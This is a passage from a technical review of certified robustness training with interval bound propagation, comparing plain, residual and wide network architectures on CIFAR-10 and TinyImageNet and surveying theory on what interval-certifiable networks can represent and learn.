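| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.36 | 28.86 |

The tuned network is ahead in eight of the ten rows. The comparison isn't quite fair to the wider networks, which had less tuning and, at 8/255, 160 epochs of training instead of 240 or more. With equal tuning and training, they might well move ahead again. But the table does show that networks of ordinary width still had a lot of room to improve when researchers first measured the benefit of widening them.

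On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBENCH had already tuned CROWN-IBP to 67.60% standard and 57.11% certified accuracy. A broader search by Kaulen and colleagues found a CNN7 that reached 76.33% and 60.94%. Much of the gain came from keeping some of the ordinary loss on unmodified images throughout training, which recent work had dropped.

The largest gains on an unchanged architecture came on TinyImageNet. In 2021, Shi and colleagues reached 17.87% certified accuracy with CNN7, using plain IBP and certifying with interval bounds alone. MTL-IBP with a complete verifier raised this to 26.09%, tuning in CTBENCH raised it to 27.73%, and tuning by Kaulen and colleagues raised it to 30.67%. Standard accuracy rose from 25.92% to 39.75% over the same steps. Plain IBP reaches only 21.82% with equally thorough tuning, so the newer loss accounts for about nine of the thirteen points gained. Doubling the width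 added less than half a point with either method.

These results come from settings that use very little of the IBP loss. In the best MTL-IBP networks for TinyImageNet, the loss has a weight of only 0.001. The best SABR networks propagate a box whose radius is about 0.1% to 0.2% of the training radius. Extra parameters might therefore help more here than in the sweeps with plain IBP.

TinyImageNet would be the natural place to look for such an effect. With ordinary training, CNN7 reaches only 48.0% standard accuracy there, compared with 91.3% on CIFAR-10. The certified network's 39.75% is only about eight points lower than the 48.0%, so the size of CNN7 may itself be a limit. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap is nearly 40 points, and the network clearly has capacity that certified training cannot use. Kaulen and colleagues compared architectures only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and did not test TinyImageNet,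 the more promising benchmark.

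## Residual and dense networks trained with interval losses

The architectures compared so far are plain chains, in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. In ordinary deep learning, skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, let networks benefit from more depth. Researchers trained several of these residual networks with interval losses between 2019 and 2021. Most of them learned, but CNN7 or a close variant usually certified more images. The one clear exception was a wide residual network on TinyImageNet, which had lost its lead a year later.

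### How a skip connection affects the bounds

A residual block computes x + B(x), where the branch B usually consists of two convolutions with a ReLU between them. IBP adds the radius of x to the radius of the branch, so it misses any cancellation between the skip path and the branch.

A residual block with a single neuron and the branch B(x) = −x/2 outputs x/2, so the true radius falls from r to r/2. IBP instead adds the branch's radius r/2 to the skip connection's radius r and gets 1.5r. After four such blocks the true radius is r/16 and the IBP radius is about 5.1r, which is 81 times as large. A plain chain of single neurons would have exact bounds because it has only one path. The skip connection adds a second path, and IBP treats the two as independent even though both depend on x, just as interval arithmetic does when it computes x − x.

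If every branch multiplies the radius by g, n blocks multiply it by

(1 + g)ⁿ

For 16 blocks, (1 + g)^16 is 65,536 if g is 1 and about 4.6 if g is 0.1. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same sum for a related quantity, the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. A residual block's constant is at most 1 plus the constant of its branch.

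A signal can go through or around each of the 16 branches, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 routes through the network. In the formula, a route through k branches adds gᵏ to the IBP factor. All routes contribute equally when g = 1, but when g = 0.1, routes through at most two branches make up 83% of the total, so the network is effectively shallow under IBP.

In a dense network, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers, concatenated instead of added as in a residual network. Concatenating intervals loses no precision, but the next layer combines them, and IBP then treats an early output and the later ones computed from it as independent. If each new layer's radius is g times the sum of all earlier radii, that sum grows by a factor of 1 + g per layer, as in a residual network.

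With common starting weights, a branch's growth factor g is far above 1. Under Xavier initialisation, a 3×3 convolution with 64 channels widens intervals about sixfold, so a branch with two of them has a g of about 36. The skip path adds only 1 to this, so the bounds grow almost as fast as in a plain chain with the same convolutions. Skip connections slow the growth only if g is small.

Skip connections also remove one way of shrinking the bounds. A plain layer with small weights narrows its intervals, but adding an identity skip to a branch that scales interval widths by g gives a total factor of 1 + g, which is never less than 1. A residual network has to shrink its intervals elsewhere, for example with ReLUs after the additions or in the few blocks where the skip path has its own weights.

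### Small branches make the bounds tighter

The factor (1 + g)ⁿ describes the size of the bound, but tightness also depends on the true radius, which we can approximate with a calculation like the one for plain chains. Suppose each branch is one matrix of random Gaussian weights, d neurons wide, and let s be the factor by which it typically changes a vector's length.

- **IBP's radius.** Per unit of ε, it averages (1 + g)ⁿ, where g = s√(2d/π).
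- **The true radius.** The effect of one input starts as a vector of length 1. The branch adds a random vector that is on average at right angles to it, so each block multiplies the average squared length by 1 + s². After n blocks, 1 of this total still comes from the input's own skip path, and the remaining (1 + s²)ⁿ − 1 is spread evenly over the d neurons. Adding up the absolute values gives about 1 + √(2d/π) √((1 + s²)ⁿ − 1).

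The table gives the results for 16 blocks of width 64.

| g | s | IBP radius | True radius | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 65,536 | 5.4 | 0.00008 |
| 6.4 | 1 | 8 × 10¹³ | 1,600 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A plain chain of 16 such matrices has a τ of about 8 × 10⁻¹³, and rescaling its weights can't change that. The residual network in the last row, whose branches are as strong as their inputs, is only about 25 times tighter. With g = 0.1, its IBP box is only about three times too large. Rescaling the weights can change τ in a residual network because the skip path keeps its strength when the branch shrinks.

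The starting weights that Shi and colleagues designed to keep interval lengths constant correspond to g = 1. Each addition then doubles the interval length, however many inputs the layer has. To cancel the doubling, they suggest halving the weights that follow each addition. This stops the growth, but it shrinks the skip path and the branch together, so τ stays at 0.00008 in the linear example. Shrinking only the branches would improve both the size and the tightness of the bounds.

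Starting with small weights does not keep a residual branch's output small if the branch ends with batch normalisation, which rescales the output to a fixed spread unless its own scaling factor also starts small. Interval bounds also loosen inside a real branch, between its two convolutions. The branches still need to grow during training, because a network whose branches stay tiny gains little from its depth.

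### Residual networks with 18 or more layers

Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, tried the deepest networks. They trained all their residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their difficulties began at 18 layers with SkipNet-18, which has only a few skip connections. Trained with the usual IBP recipe, it reached 10.2% standard accuracy, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

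A different objective made the network trainable. Training placed a very small box at a random point within the permitted range, rather than around the image itself, and grew it to full size. SkipNet-18 then reached 28.5% standard and 20.5% certified accuracy. Replacing the ordinary loss in the mixture with an adversarial one raised certified accuracy to 21.2%. SABR and MTL-IBP later made similar ideas standard, using boxes that stay small and adversarial losses that keep a large weight.

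Mirman and colleagues also introduced abstract layers, which change how the program computes bounds but not what the network computes. Their bounds use a hybrid zonotope, which gives each neuron a private error, as in IBP, plus error terms shared with other neurons. In the example with B(x) = −x/2, a shared term has weight 1 on the skip path and −1/2 on the branch, so it has the correct weight of 1/2 in the sum. Each shared term adds computation in every later layer, so a correlation layer turns private errors into shared terms only for a chosen set of neurons, and a decorrelation layer turns shared terms back into private errors.

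Abstract layers address the cancellation that IBP loses at a skip connection, but the gains were small and inconsistent. In ResNet-Tiny, a 12-layer residual network, a few well-placed abstract layers raised certified accuracy from 17.7% to 19.6% with one training objective but lowered it from 19.6% to 19.2% with another. In SkipNet-18, abstract layers combined with an extra loss in the middle of the network lowered certified accuracy from 20.5% to 18.5%. The extra loss was added because the bounds of a deep network can overflow the computer's number format before they reach the output.

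The following table lists the best result for each residual or dense network, with two plain convolutional networks from the paper's appendix for comparison.

| Network | Structure | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | plain, 3 ReLU layers | 0.13 million | 42.6 | 24.9 |
| ConvLargeIBP | plain, 6 ReLU layers | 7 million | 46.2 | 27.2 |
| ResNet-Tiny | residual, 12 layers | 18 million | 40.2 | 23.2 |
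| SkipNet-18 | 18 layers, few skips | 16 million | 28.4 | 21.2 |
| ResNet-18 | residual, 18 layers | 15 million | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-34 | residual, 34 layers | 25 million | 35.1 | 19.5 |
| DenseNet-100 | dense, 99 layers | 4.5 million | 36.4 | 21.9 |
| ResNet-Large | wide residual | 66 million | 38.1 | 3.0 |

ConvSmall has fewer than 5,000 neurons, yet it certified more images than any residual or dense network in the table. ConvLargeIBP did best on both measures. Judging by its neuron and parameter counts, it is CNN7 with 200 neurons instead of 512 in the sixth layer. The comparison isn't controlled, because Mirman and colleagues chose the training objective separately for each residual network. They also certified DenseNet-100 with plain boxes because of its size, and used the more precise hybrid zonotopes for the others. Still, the deep networks were well behind the best results of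 their time, since Gowal and colleagues had already reached 32.0% with CNN7's predecessor.

The closest comparison to a test of depth alone is between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. ResNet-34's standard accuracy was 2.8 points higher, and its certified accuracy was 2.8 points lower. The two networks were trained with different objectives, so these differences may only reflect a different trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. The comparison provides no evidence that the extra 16 layers helped certification.

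ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 were trainable without extra abstract layers in the middle of the network, while ResNet-Large needed every technique and still certified only 3.0%. Mirman and colleagues suggest that the length of the shortest route matters. In a network with many short routes, training can first find a small robust network and then use the branches only where they don't hurt the bounds too much. The shortest route through ResNet-18 crosses seven layers with weights, as many as CNN7 has. In ResNet-Large, every skip path has its own convolution, so even the shortest route crosses ten. Mirman and colleagues also stopped training ResNet-Large after 100 epochs because each one took almost nine minutes, so its low score may partly reflect unfinished training.

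The suggestion fits the route calculation above, in which small branches leave mostly short routes. It could explain why very deep residual networks can be trained at all, but it doesn't explain why they do worse than small plain networks. A block whose branch is switched off passes its input on, so a residual network should be able to copy a shallower network much more easily than a plain chain can. Either training failed to shrink the branches enough, or the network that remained after shrinking them was poor. Measuring how much each branch contributes after training would help show which happened.

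### Wide residual networks and harder datasets

In *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a residual network with few but wide blocks, on a dataset with more classes. They used ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and a perturbation radius of 1/255. The network had 1.8 million hidden neurons and 8 million parameters, which is almost eight times as many neurons as CNN7 but about half as many parameters.

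With plain IBP training, the network reached 16.0% standard and 6.1% certified accuracy on 1,000 classes, where guessing would give 0.1%. These were the first nontrivial certificates for ImageNet at any size. Ordinary training gave a much higher standard accuracy of 51.2% on the same task, and adversarial training gave 48.5%. The adversarially trained network also classified 30.0% of the images correctly under attack, compared with 9.1% for the IBP network. A complete verifier was too slow for a network of this size, so the 6.1% was computed with interval bounds alone. Gowal and colleagues reported no smaller network on these images, so the experiment shows that IBP training can work on a large residual network but not whether the larger size helped.

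Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) made the first direct comparison in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. Earlier implementations of bounds more precise than IBP had needed separate derivations for each kind of network. Their library derives these bounds automatically for any network, much as deep learning software derives gradients. They then trained four architectures with plain IBP and with a version of CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and more precise linear bounds from the output backwards.

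CROWN-IBP originally had to bound the score difference for each class separately, which is impractical with 200 classes. Xu and colleagues avoided this with a method they call loss fusion, which treats the loss as the network's only output, so one backward calculation is enough. With loss fusion, training was only about three to five times slower than ordinary training, even on TinyImageNet.

The comparison covered CNN7, a DenseNet, a WideResNet and a ResNeXt, which is a residual network whose branches split into parallel groups of channels. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

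| Network | CIFAR-10, 8/255: IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255: CROWN-IBP | TinyImageNet, 1/255: IBP | TinyImageNet, 1/255: CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 30.44 | 33.38 | 12.04 | 12.69 |
| DenseNet | 30.41 | 32.43 | 13.13 | 14.56 |
| WideResNet | 29.96 | 32.23 | 14.85 | 15.86 |
| ResNeXt | 29.59 | 31.75 | 12.30 | 13.05 |

On CIFAR-10, CNN7 was ahead with both losses, though with plain IBP its lead over the DenseNet was negligible. It also trained fastest, taking 33 seconds per epoch with CROWN-IBP, compared with 56 for the ResNeXt, 75 for the WideResNet and 91 for the DenseNet. Moving from IBP to the more precise bounds of CROWN-IBP added 2.9 points for CNN7 and between 2.0 and 2.3 for the more complicated networks.

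On TinyImageNet, by contrast, all three larger architectures beat CNN7. The WideResNet had the largest lead, 3.2 points with CROWN-IBP, and its standard accuracy was 27.8%, compared with 21.6% for CNN7. Xu and colleagues also trained a WideResNet on downscaled ImageNet images and certified 8.7% of them, up from the 6.1% Gowal and colleagues certified with plain IBP. Standard accuracy hardly changed, at 16.2%.

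### Why CNN7 fell behind on TinyImageNet

A larger network may help more on TinyImageNet because the task is harder. TinyImageNet has 200 classes instead of ten, twice as many training images as CIFAR-10, and four times as many pixels per image. Results from ordinary training suggest that CNN7's size limits performance more on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The radius of 1/255 is also small, so training needs to constrain the weights less.

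If extra capacity was the reason, it probably came from width. Shi and colleagues describe a smaller WideResNet for TinyImageNet, with three residual blocks and a widening factor of ten. Assuming the usual two convolutions per block, its longest path has about nine weight layers, two more than CNN7. The ResNeXt for TinyImageNet had six blocks and, assuming the usual three convolutions in each, was more than twice as deep. It did much worse than the WideResNet in both papers, but it was also narrow, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from depth and how much from having too few channels.

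Part of the lead may also have come from bounds that were tighter for one network than for the other. With CROWN-IBP training, PGD attacks failed on 19.0% of the test images for CNN7 and on 20.5% for the WideResNet. These upper limits on certified accuracy are only 1.5 points apart, less than half the gap between the certified accuracies. A stronger verifier might therefore have narrowed the lead.

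A year later, Shi and colleagues added batch normalisation after every hidden layer of CNN7, the WideResNet and the ResNeXt. Their results are the strongest evidence against an advantage for the architecture. The next table shows certified accuracy with their initialisation and regularisers. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are averages over three to five runs, and the TinyImageNet figures come from the better of two training schedules.

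| Benchmark | CNN7 | WideResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 88.97 | 88.24 | 86.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 70 epochs | 31.19 | 31.29 | 29.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 160 epochs | 34.42 | 34.09 | 33.09 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.64 | 17.51 | 14.23 |

The WideResNet no longer led on TinyImageNet. Later comparisons list 17.87% for CNN7 with the same method. CNN7 was also level or slightly ahead without the new initialisation and regularisers, so they were not responsible for the change. With plain IBP, CNN7 reached 17.2% and the WideResNet 17.0%, and with CROWN-IBP they reached 17.2% and 16.9%. Compared with the plain IBP results of Xu and colleagues, CNN7 had gained about five points and the WideResNet about two, although training took 80 epochs instead of 800.

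Batch normalisation after CNN7's large fully connected layer is a plausible cause, since the earlier version lacked it and adding it had helped on CIFAR-10. But the image size also differed, because Xu and colleagues cropped the images to 56 by 56 pixels and Shi and colleagues kept them at 64 by 64. Shi and colleagues also removed the WideResNet's average pooling layer, which had hurt every training method, and made the network five times smaller to save time. Nobody in this comparison trained the full-size WideResNet with the improved setup, and it might have kept some of its lead. Doubling the width of CNN7 on TinyImageNet later added less than half a point, which suggests any remaining lead would have been modest.

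On CIFAR-10, the difference between CNN7 and the WideResNet was about as large as the variation between runs. The WideResNet took about five and a half hours to train on one GPU, compared with two and a half for CNN7. The ResNeXt took almost as long as the WideResNet and performed clearly worse on every benchmark.

On two of the three datasets, Shi and colleagues' remedies for exploding bounds helped the ResNeXt more than CNN7. The remedies added 1.9 points to the ResNeXt's certified accuracy on MNIST and 1.3 on TinyImageNet, compared with 1.0 and 0.5 for CNN7. The TinyImageNet training curves also show that the new initialisation helped the ResNeXt most in the early epochs. Exploding bounds were therefore part of the ResNeXt's problem, but a gap of more than three points remained on TinyImageNet after the remedies.

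All these scores are now out of date. With newer losses and better tuning, CNN7 has reached about 31% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, almost twice the WideResNet's 15.9%.

### An 18-layer residual network with newer losses

Those newer losses have had little testing on residual networks. The main exception is *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, which tried them on PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Before training, this network's IBP loss was more than ten billion times that of the paper's five-layer and seven-layer networks. Plain IBP training was unusable. MTL-IBP reached almost no certified accuracy under interval bounds, even though it was tuned for that measure. A related loss, Exp-IBP, reached nearly 20%.

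Exp-IBP takes the same weighted average as MTL-IBP, but of the logarithms of the two losses:

Exp-IBP loss = (adversarial loss)^(1−α) × (IBP loss)^α

If the adversarial loss is 2 and the IBP loss is 10¹², the MTL-IBP loss with α = 0.001 is about a billion, and the adversarial part has practically no influence. Bringing the IBP term down to the size of the adversarial one takes an α of about 10⁻¹². But once the IBP loss has fallen to 1,000, that α makes the IBP term negligible, and reducing it further barely changes the total. With Exp-IBP and α = 0.1, the loss starts at about 30, and halving the IBP loss lowers the total by about 7%, however large the IBP loss is. On shallow networks, where the bounds start out much smaller, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP behave almost identically.

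A loss that works well on CNN7 can fail on a deep residual network, so some of the apparent harm from depth may come from the choice of loss. Exp-IBP still did poorly on PreActResNet18, whereas CNN7 reached 29.0% with plain IBP in the same paper, also certified with interval bounds. That comparison favours CNN7, which was trained for 160 epochs with a slowly rising ε, while PreActResNet18 had a short schedule borrowed from adversarial training and no gradual rise in ε. Training PreActResNet18 with Exp-IBP on a long schedule, with ε rising gradually, would be a fairer test.

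The large comparisons of 2026 leave the question open because Kaulen and colleagues compared only plain convolutional networks and Melis and colleagues used only CNN7. Most of the evidence on residual networks therefore predates the losses that constrain the weights least, with which extra capacity is most likely to help.

There also appears to be no published measurement of τ on a residual network. The figures for PreActResNet18 are IBP losses, which depend on bound size as well as tightness. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) also describes the ratio only for a deep linear network in its review of earlier work on tightness. Local tightness would be easy to measure, because a residual network is also linear for very small input changes. The true radius comes from multiplying out the blocks with their skip paths included, and the IBP radius comes from adding the absolute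 values block by block. If τ were high in a trained network, switching off the branches one at a time would show whether training had made them agree with the skip paths or had made them too small to matter.

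## What interval-certifiable networks can represent and learn in theory

Larger networks might do poorly under IBP training because no network with precise interval bounds can fit the data well, or because training doesn't find the networks that can. Theory largely rules out the first explanation if network size is unlimited, because for any continuous function, some network approximates it closely and has nearly perfect IBP bounds. But the known constructions are extremely large, and the proof that IBP training converges covers only shallow networks at very small perturbation radii.

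### Every continuous function has a certifiable network

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds nearly match the range of f on every input box in that set. If f ranges from l to u on a box, the IBP interval lies inside [l − δ, u + δ] and contains [l + δ, u − δ]. The sign conditions for exact bounds don't prevent this, because they apply to linear networks.

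ReLUs make the difference because they can cut off values that IBP wrongly considers possible. Baader and colleagues illustrate this with a function that is 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two formulas for it are:

- 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between 0 and 2, the function ranges over [0, 1]. IBP gives [−1, 2] for the first formula because it treats the two ReLUs as independent. It gives exactly [0, 1] for the second because the outer ReLU clips the interval [−1, 1] at zero. The second layer here removes excess interval width from an earlier layer, which no later layer can do in a linear network.

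The general construction uses the same kind of clipping:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Each slice has its own function, which is 0 where f is below the slice, δ/2 where f is above it, and follows f in between. The minimum of f plus all the slices gives f back.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points.
3. For each slice, find the boxes with corners on the grid where f stays above the slice. For each of these boxes, build a "bump", a small network that outputs 1 on the box and drops to 0 before the next grid points.
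4. Add up the slice's bumps, clip the sum at 1, and multiply by δ/2.

If f is well above a slice throughout an input box, one of the bumps is exactly 1 there, and clipping removes anything the other bumps add. If f is well below the slice, all the bumps are exactly 0. IBP's bounds can therefore be inexact only for the two slices nearest each end of f's true range, so the error at each end is at most δ.

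The construction requires an enormous network. An input box that straddles two grid cells would get a lower bound of 0 from each cell's bump, so the construction needs bumps for grid boxes of every size, not just for single cells. Even with only two grid points per input, d inputs give 3ᵈ boxes, counting those that are flat in some directions. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is about 10³⁷⁴ boxes, and a useful grid would have to be much finer.

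### Other activations and the cost of construction

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions. The proof requires only that copies of the activation can be combined into a function that never decreases and levels off at a different value at each end. Sigmoid and tanh have this shape, and so does ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which resembles the ramp activation that Lyu and colleagues used for training. Multiplying the input by a large number makes such a function close to a step, and steps can be combined into bumps.

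With ReLUs, their bump takes 4d + 2 neurons, compared with 10d − 3 for the earlier design by their count. The complete network has six hidden layers, the same number as CNN7, regardless of the number of inputs or how small δ is. Only the width grows, so the theorem requires no more depth than CNN7 has, although a deeper network might need far fewer neurons.

For a finite set of images, approximate bounds are enough for perfect certification. Suppose a continuous classifier is robust at ε on every image, and its output never falls exactly on the decision boundary under any permitted change. Wang and colleagues proved that there is then a network that agrees with this classifier on every image and that IBP certifies at ε on all of them. They choose the error in the bounds, δ, to be smaller than the minimum distance between the classifier's output and the decision boundary under those changes.

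Computers round numbers, and rounding the weights in these constructions would break the proofs. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for rounded arithmetic. For every rounded target function on inputs between −1 and 1, there is a floating-point network that matches it exactly and has exact IBP bounds. This holds even without an activation function, because rounding alone makes the layers nonlinear.

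Unless P = NP, no fast method can convert every network into one with precise IBP bounds. Running IBP once on the converted network would give the original network's range, and Wang and colleagues showed that estimating this range is NP-hard. Their result applies to networks whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1, and it holds for any allowed error below 1/2. If an error of 1/2 is allowed, the answer [1/2, 1/2] always works. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network whose maximum is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment makes the formula true, and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise.

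This worst-case result covers networks that encode logic puzzles, evaluated on input boxes that contain every possible input. The proof doesn't show that certifying photographs at 2/255 is hard, because that task needs good bounds only on small boxes around realistic images, and training doesn't have to reproduce a given network.

### Where different inputs give the same output

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) identifies limits that apply to ReLU networks of any size or architecture. These limits arise where a function is not invertible because several inputs give the same output. If a network outputs y at several inputs, some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs has an IBP interval that contains y, even if the network never outputs y in that inner box.

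In one example, three points lie on a line at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle point in the positive class and the outer two in the negative class. Each point's region can extend almost 1 in both directions before it meets its neighbour's. A network that is robust on all of these regions must cross zero at −1 and at 1. By the theorem, some interval strictly between −1 and 1 then has an IBP bound that includes 0, although the network's output is positive throughout that interval. IBP therefore fails to certify the middle point at some radius below 1.

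It can come as close as we like, however. Consider the network

f(x) = 1 − (ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(−x − a)) / (1 − a)

which crosses zero at −1 and 1 for any a from 0 up to, but not including, 1. On an interval from −r to r with r above a, only one of the ReLUs can be above zero at a time, but IBP lets both reach their maximum together. As a result, it certifies the middle point only for r below (1 + a)/2. That limit is 0.5 for a = 0 and 0.995 for a = 0.99, where the slopes are 100 times as steep. The impossibility theorem and the existence theorem are therefore compatible: IBP misses only the last sliver before the regions touch.

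Mirman and colleagues suggest that their results explain the gap between certified and standard accuracy. The three-point theorem only weakly supports this, because it requires certification at every radius up to the point where the regions meet. A benchmark uses a single ε, and the theorem doesn't apply if images of different classes are more than 2ε apart.

Their second theorem is more relevant to network size. It concerns points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and certification at radius α. No network with one hidden layer, however wide, can give the correct outputs of 1 or −1 at the points and also have IBP certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of them. For α = 0.5, this rules out certifying nine or more points. Once a ReLU switches on, it stays on for every input further along in that direction, so many ReLUs are on at once near the ends of the line. Their slopes cancel in the function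 but add up in the IBP bounds.

A second hidden layer removes this limit. One ReLU inside another can form a step that rises and then stays flat, as in the clipping example, and IBP bounds each step exactly. If every step lies between two neighbouring regions, all the steps are constant within each region and no error builds up. Two ReLUs per change of label are then enough for any number of points and any α below 1. Depth can therefore overcome a limit that width can't, but these examples show this only for the move from one hidden layer to two.

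### Functions with exact bounds

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which piecewise linear functions a ReLU network can represent with exact bounds for every input box. With one input, IBP can be exact for any function that only rises or only falls, because nested ReLUs can build it from steps. It can't be exact for |x|, which takes every positive value twice. The linear bounds behind CROWN-IBP can be exact for |x| and every other convex function of one input.

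The triangle relaxation replaces each unstable ReLU with the smallest convex region that contains its graph. It is the most precise method that treats each ReLU separately, but it cannot always give exact bounds for the maximum of two inputs x and y. One network for this maximum is y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the relaxation allows the ReLU to be as high as (x − y + 1)/2. At x = y = 1 this gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. IBP gives an upper bound of 2. Baader and colleagues proved that no other finite ReLU network for the maximum avoids this problem, even though evaluating the maximum at two corners of the box gives the exact range.

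*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) showed that methods which treat several ReLUs together also fail to give exact bounds on some networks, but that adding a polynomial number of carefully designed ReLUs makes these methods' bounds exact. Extra neurons can therefore help with certification even when they don't change the function the network computes.

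Certification doesn't need exact bounds, however. Even if no network can represent a function with exact bounds, a network can still represent it with an error too small to matter.

### When IBP training provably succeeds

*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* studies the training of a two-class network with one hidden layer of m ReLUs. The hidden weights start as random Gaussian values, while the output weights are randomly set to 1 or −1 and stay fixed. Training lowers the IBP loss in infinitely small steps, with ε at its full value from the start. The paper assumes that each of the n training examples has d inputs between ε and 1, and that no permitted changes can make two examples point in the same direction.

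Under these assumptions, training reaches a point where IBP certifies every training example, with probability at least 1 − p, if

ε ≲ p²λ² / (d^2.5 n⁴)

m ≳ (d^1.5 n⁴ / (p²λ² − ε d^2.5 n⁴))²

where ≲ and ≳ ignore constant factors. The number λ measures how differently the training examples affect the hidden weights at the start, and is small if two examples are nearly alike. The theorem as printed has a plus sign in the second denominator and some different powers. The versions here follow from the last inequality in its proof and agree with the paper's own result for ε = 0. There is also a second limit on ε,

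ε ≲ √(2d) R / ln(ξ√(2πd/R)), with R = √(2π) ξpλ / (384 d^1.5 n²)

where ξ is a lower limit on the length of each input vector. With many examples, this is much easier to satisfy than the first limit.

These conditions are extreme. For the paper's experiment on MNIST twos and fives, which has about 11,000 training images of 784 pixels each, ε would have to be below about 10⁻²³ and the width at least 10⁴¹, even with λ and p set to 1 and the constants ignored. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so training may well succeed far outside them.

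The proof also shows why width can't make up for a large ε. In a wider network each neuron's weights change more slowly, so training can run for a time proportional to √m before too many ReLUs switch on or off. But the IBP loss at the start has a part proportional to ε√m, and the time needed to remove it grows at the same rate. The proof therefore fails at any width once ε is above a certain value. At ε = 0 that part of the loss disappears, and the proof always works if the network is wide enough.

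The training in this theorem also differs from CNN7's. In the theorem, the hidden weights hardly move, so most opposing paths remain and the bounds stay very loose. IBP can certify the examples only because ε is so small. In CNN7, IBP training changes the weights enough to make the bounds fairly tight. The theorem covers only a single hidden layer, so we can't draw conclusions about depth from it.

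Other research, including *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020), studies how network size affects robustness without certificates. In *Robustness in deep learning* (2022), Zhu, Liu and colleagues proved that extra width reduces average robustness in under-parameterised networks and improves it in over-parameterised ones, while the effect of depth depends on the starting weights and the type of training.

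### Too little capacity or failed training

Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude from their existence theorem that if training fails to find an accurate network that IBP can certify, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. When added depth doesn't help, the optimiser is the more likely cause, because a 13-layer network with wide enough layers can reproduce a seven-layer network and its bounds.

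The theory does not settle whether certified training needs much wider networks. The bottleneck theorem of Mao and colleagues suggests that a network needs wider layers to handle boxes than to handle the images themselves, and even a CNN7 with 16 times the usual width is tiny compared with the networks in the existence proofs. But those proofs give only an upper limit on the size required, and a much smaller network might be enough. The networks constructed in the proofs would also be hard to reach by gradient descent. They are flat almost everywhere, with very steep walls between the flat parts, so most images would produce no gradient.

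The existence theorems also do not cover generalisation. They assume the function is already known, whereas training uses only a finite set of labelled images. A network that IBP certifies on every training image could still do badly on new ones.

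## Whether tighter bounds or other layer types let larger networks help

If loose interval bounds stop larger networks from helping, training with tighter bounds should make extra channels and layers more useful. There is some evidence that it does so for channels at small perturbation radii. There is little evidence either way for layers, because the tightest bounds used in training so far require too much computation even for CNN7. Some other layer types keep intervals from growing at any depth, but they do this by restricting how a layer can combine its inputs.

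### Linear bounds and CROWN-IBP

IBP keeps only an interval for each neuron and discards how the neuron depends on the inputs. A linear relaxation keeps some of that dependence by bounding each neuron between two linear functions. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, works as follows:

1. Find an interval [l, u] for the value z that enters each ReLU.
2. Enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and has slope u/(u − l). The lower line is z itself if u is larger than |l|, and 0 otherwise.
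3. Start from the formula for the output and replace each ReLU with one of its lines, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. An upper bound needs the upper line where the ReLU's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative.
4. Set each input to whichever end of its interval gives the worst result.

In the two-neuron example from the start, the second hidden neuron receives z = x₁ − x₂, which lies in [−0.1, 0.3]. Its lines are z below and 0.75z + 0.075 above. Substituting the upper line into y₁ = h₁ + h₂ + 0.3 gives

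y₁ ≤ 1.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.375 ≤ 1.65

The true maximum is 1.6, and IBP gives an upper bound of 1.8. CROWN gives a tighter bound because most of the x₂ in h₁ cancels against the x₂ in h₂ before the last step. CROWN also gives y₁ ≥ 1.2 and y₂ ≤ 1.1, which is enough to certify the input.

Step 1 takes the most computation because CROWN repeats the backward calculation for every hidden layer, so the total computation grows with the square of the depth. According to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, linear relaxations can make training hundreds of times slower. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for step 1 and runs the backward calculation only once, from the output. In most of the paper's experiments, the loss starts with these linear bounds and gradually switches to plain IBP bounds as ε rises, but on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it keeps the linear bounds to the end.

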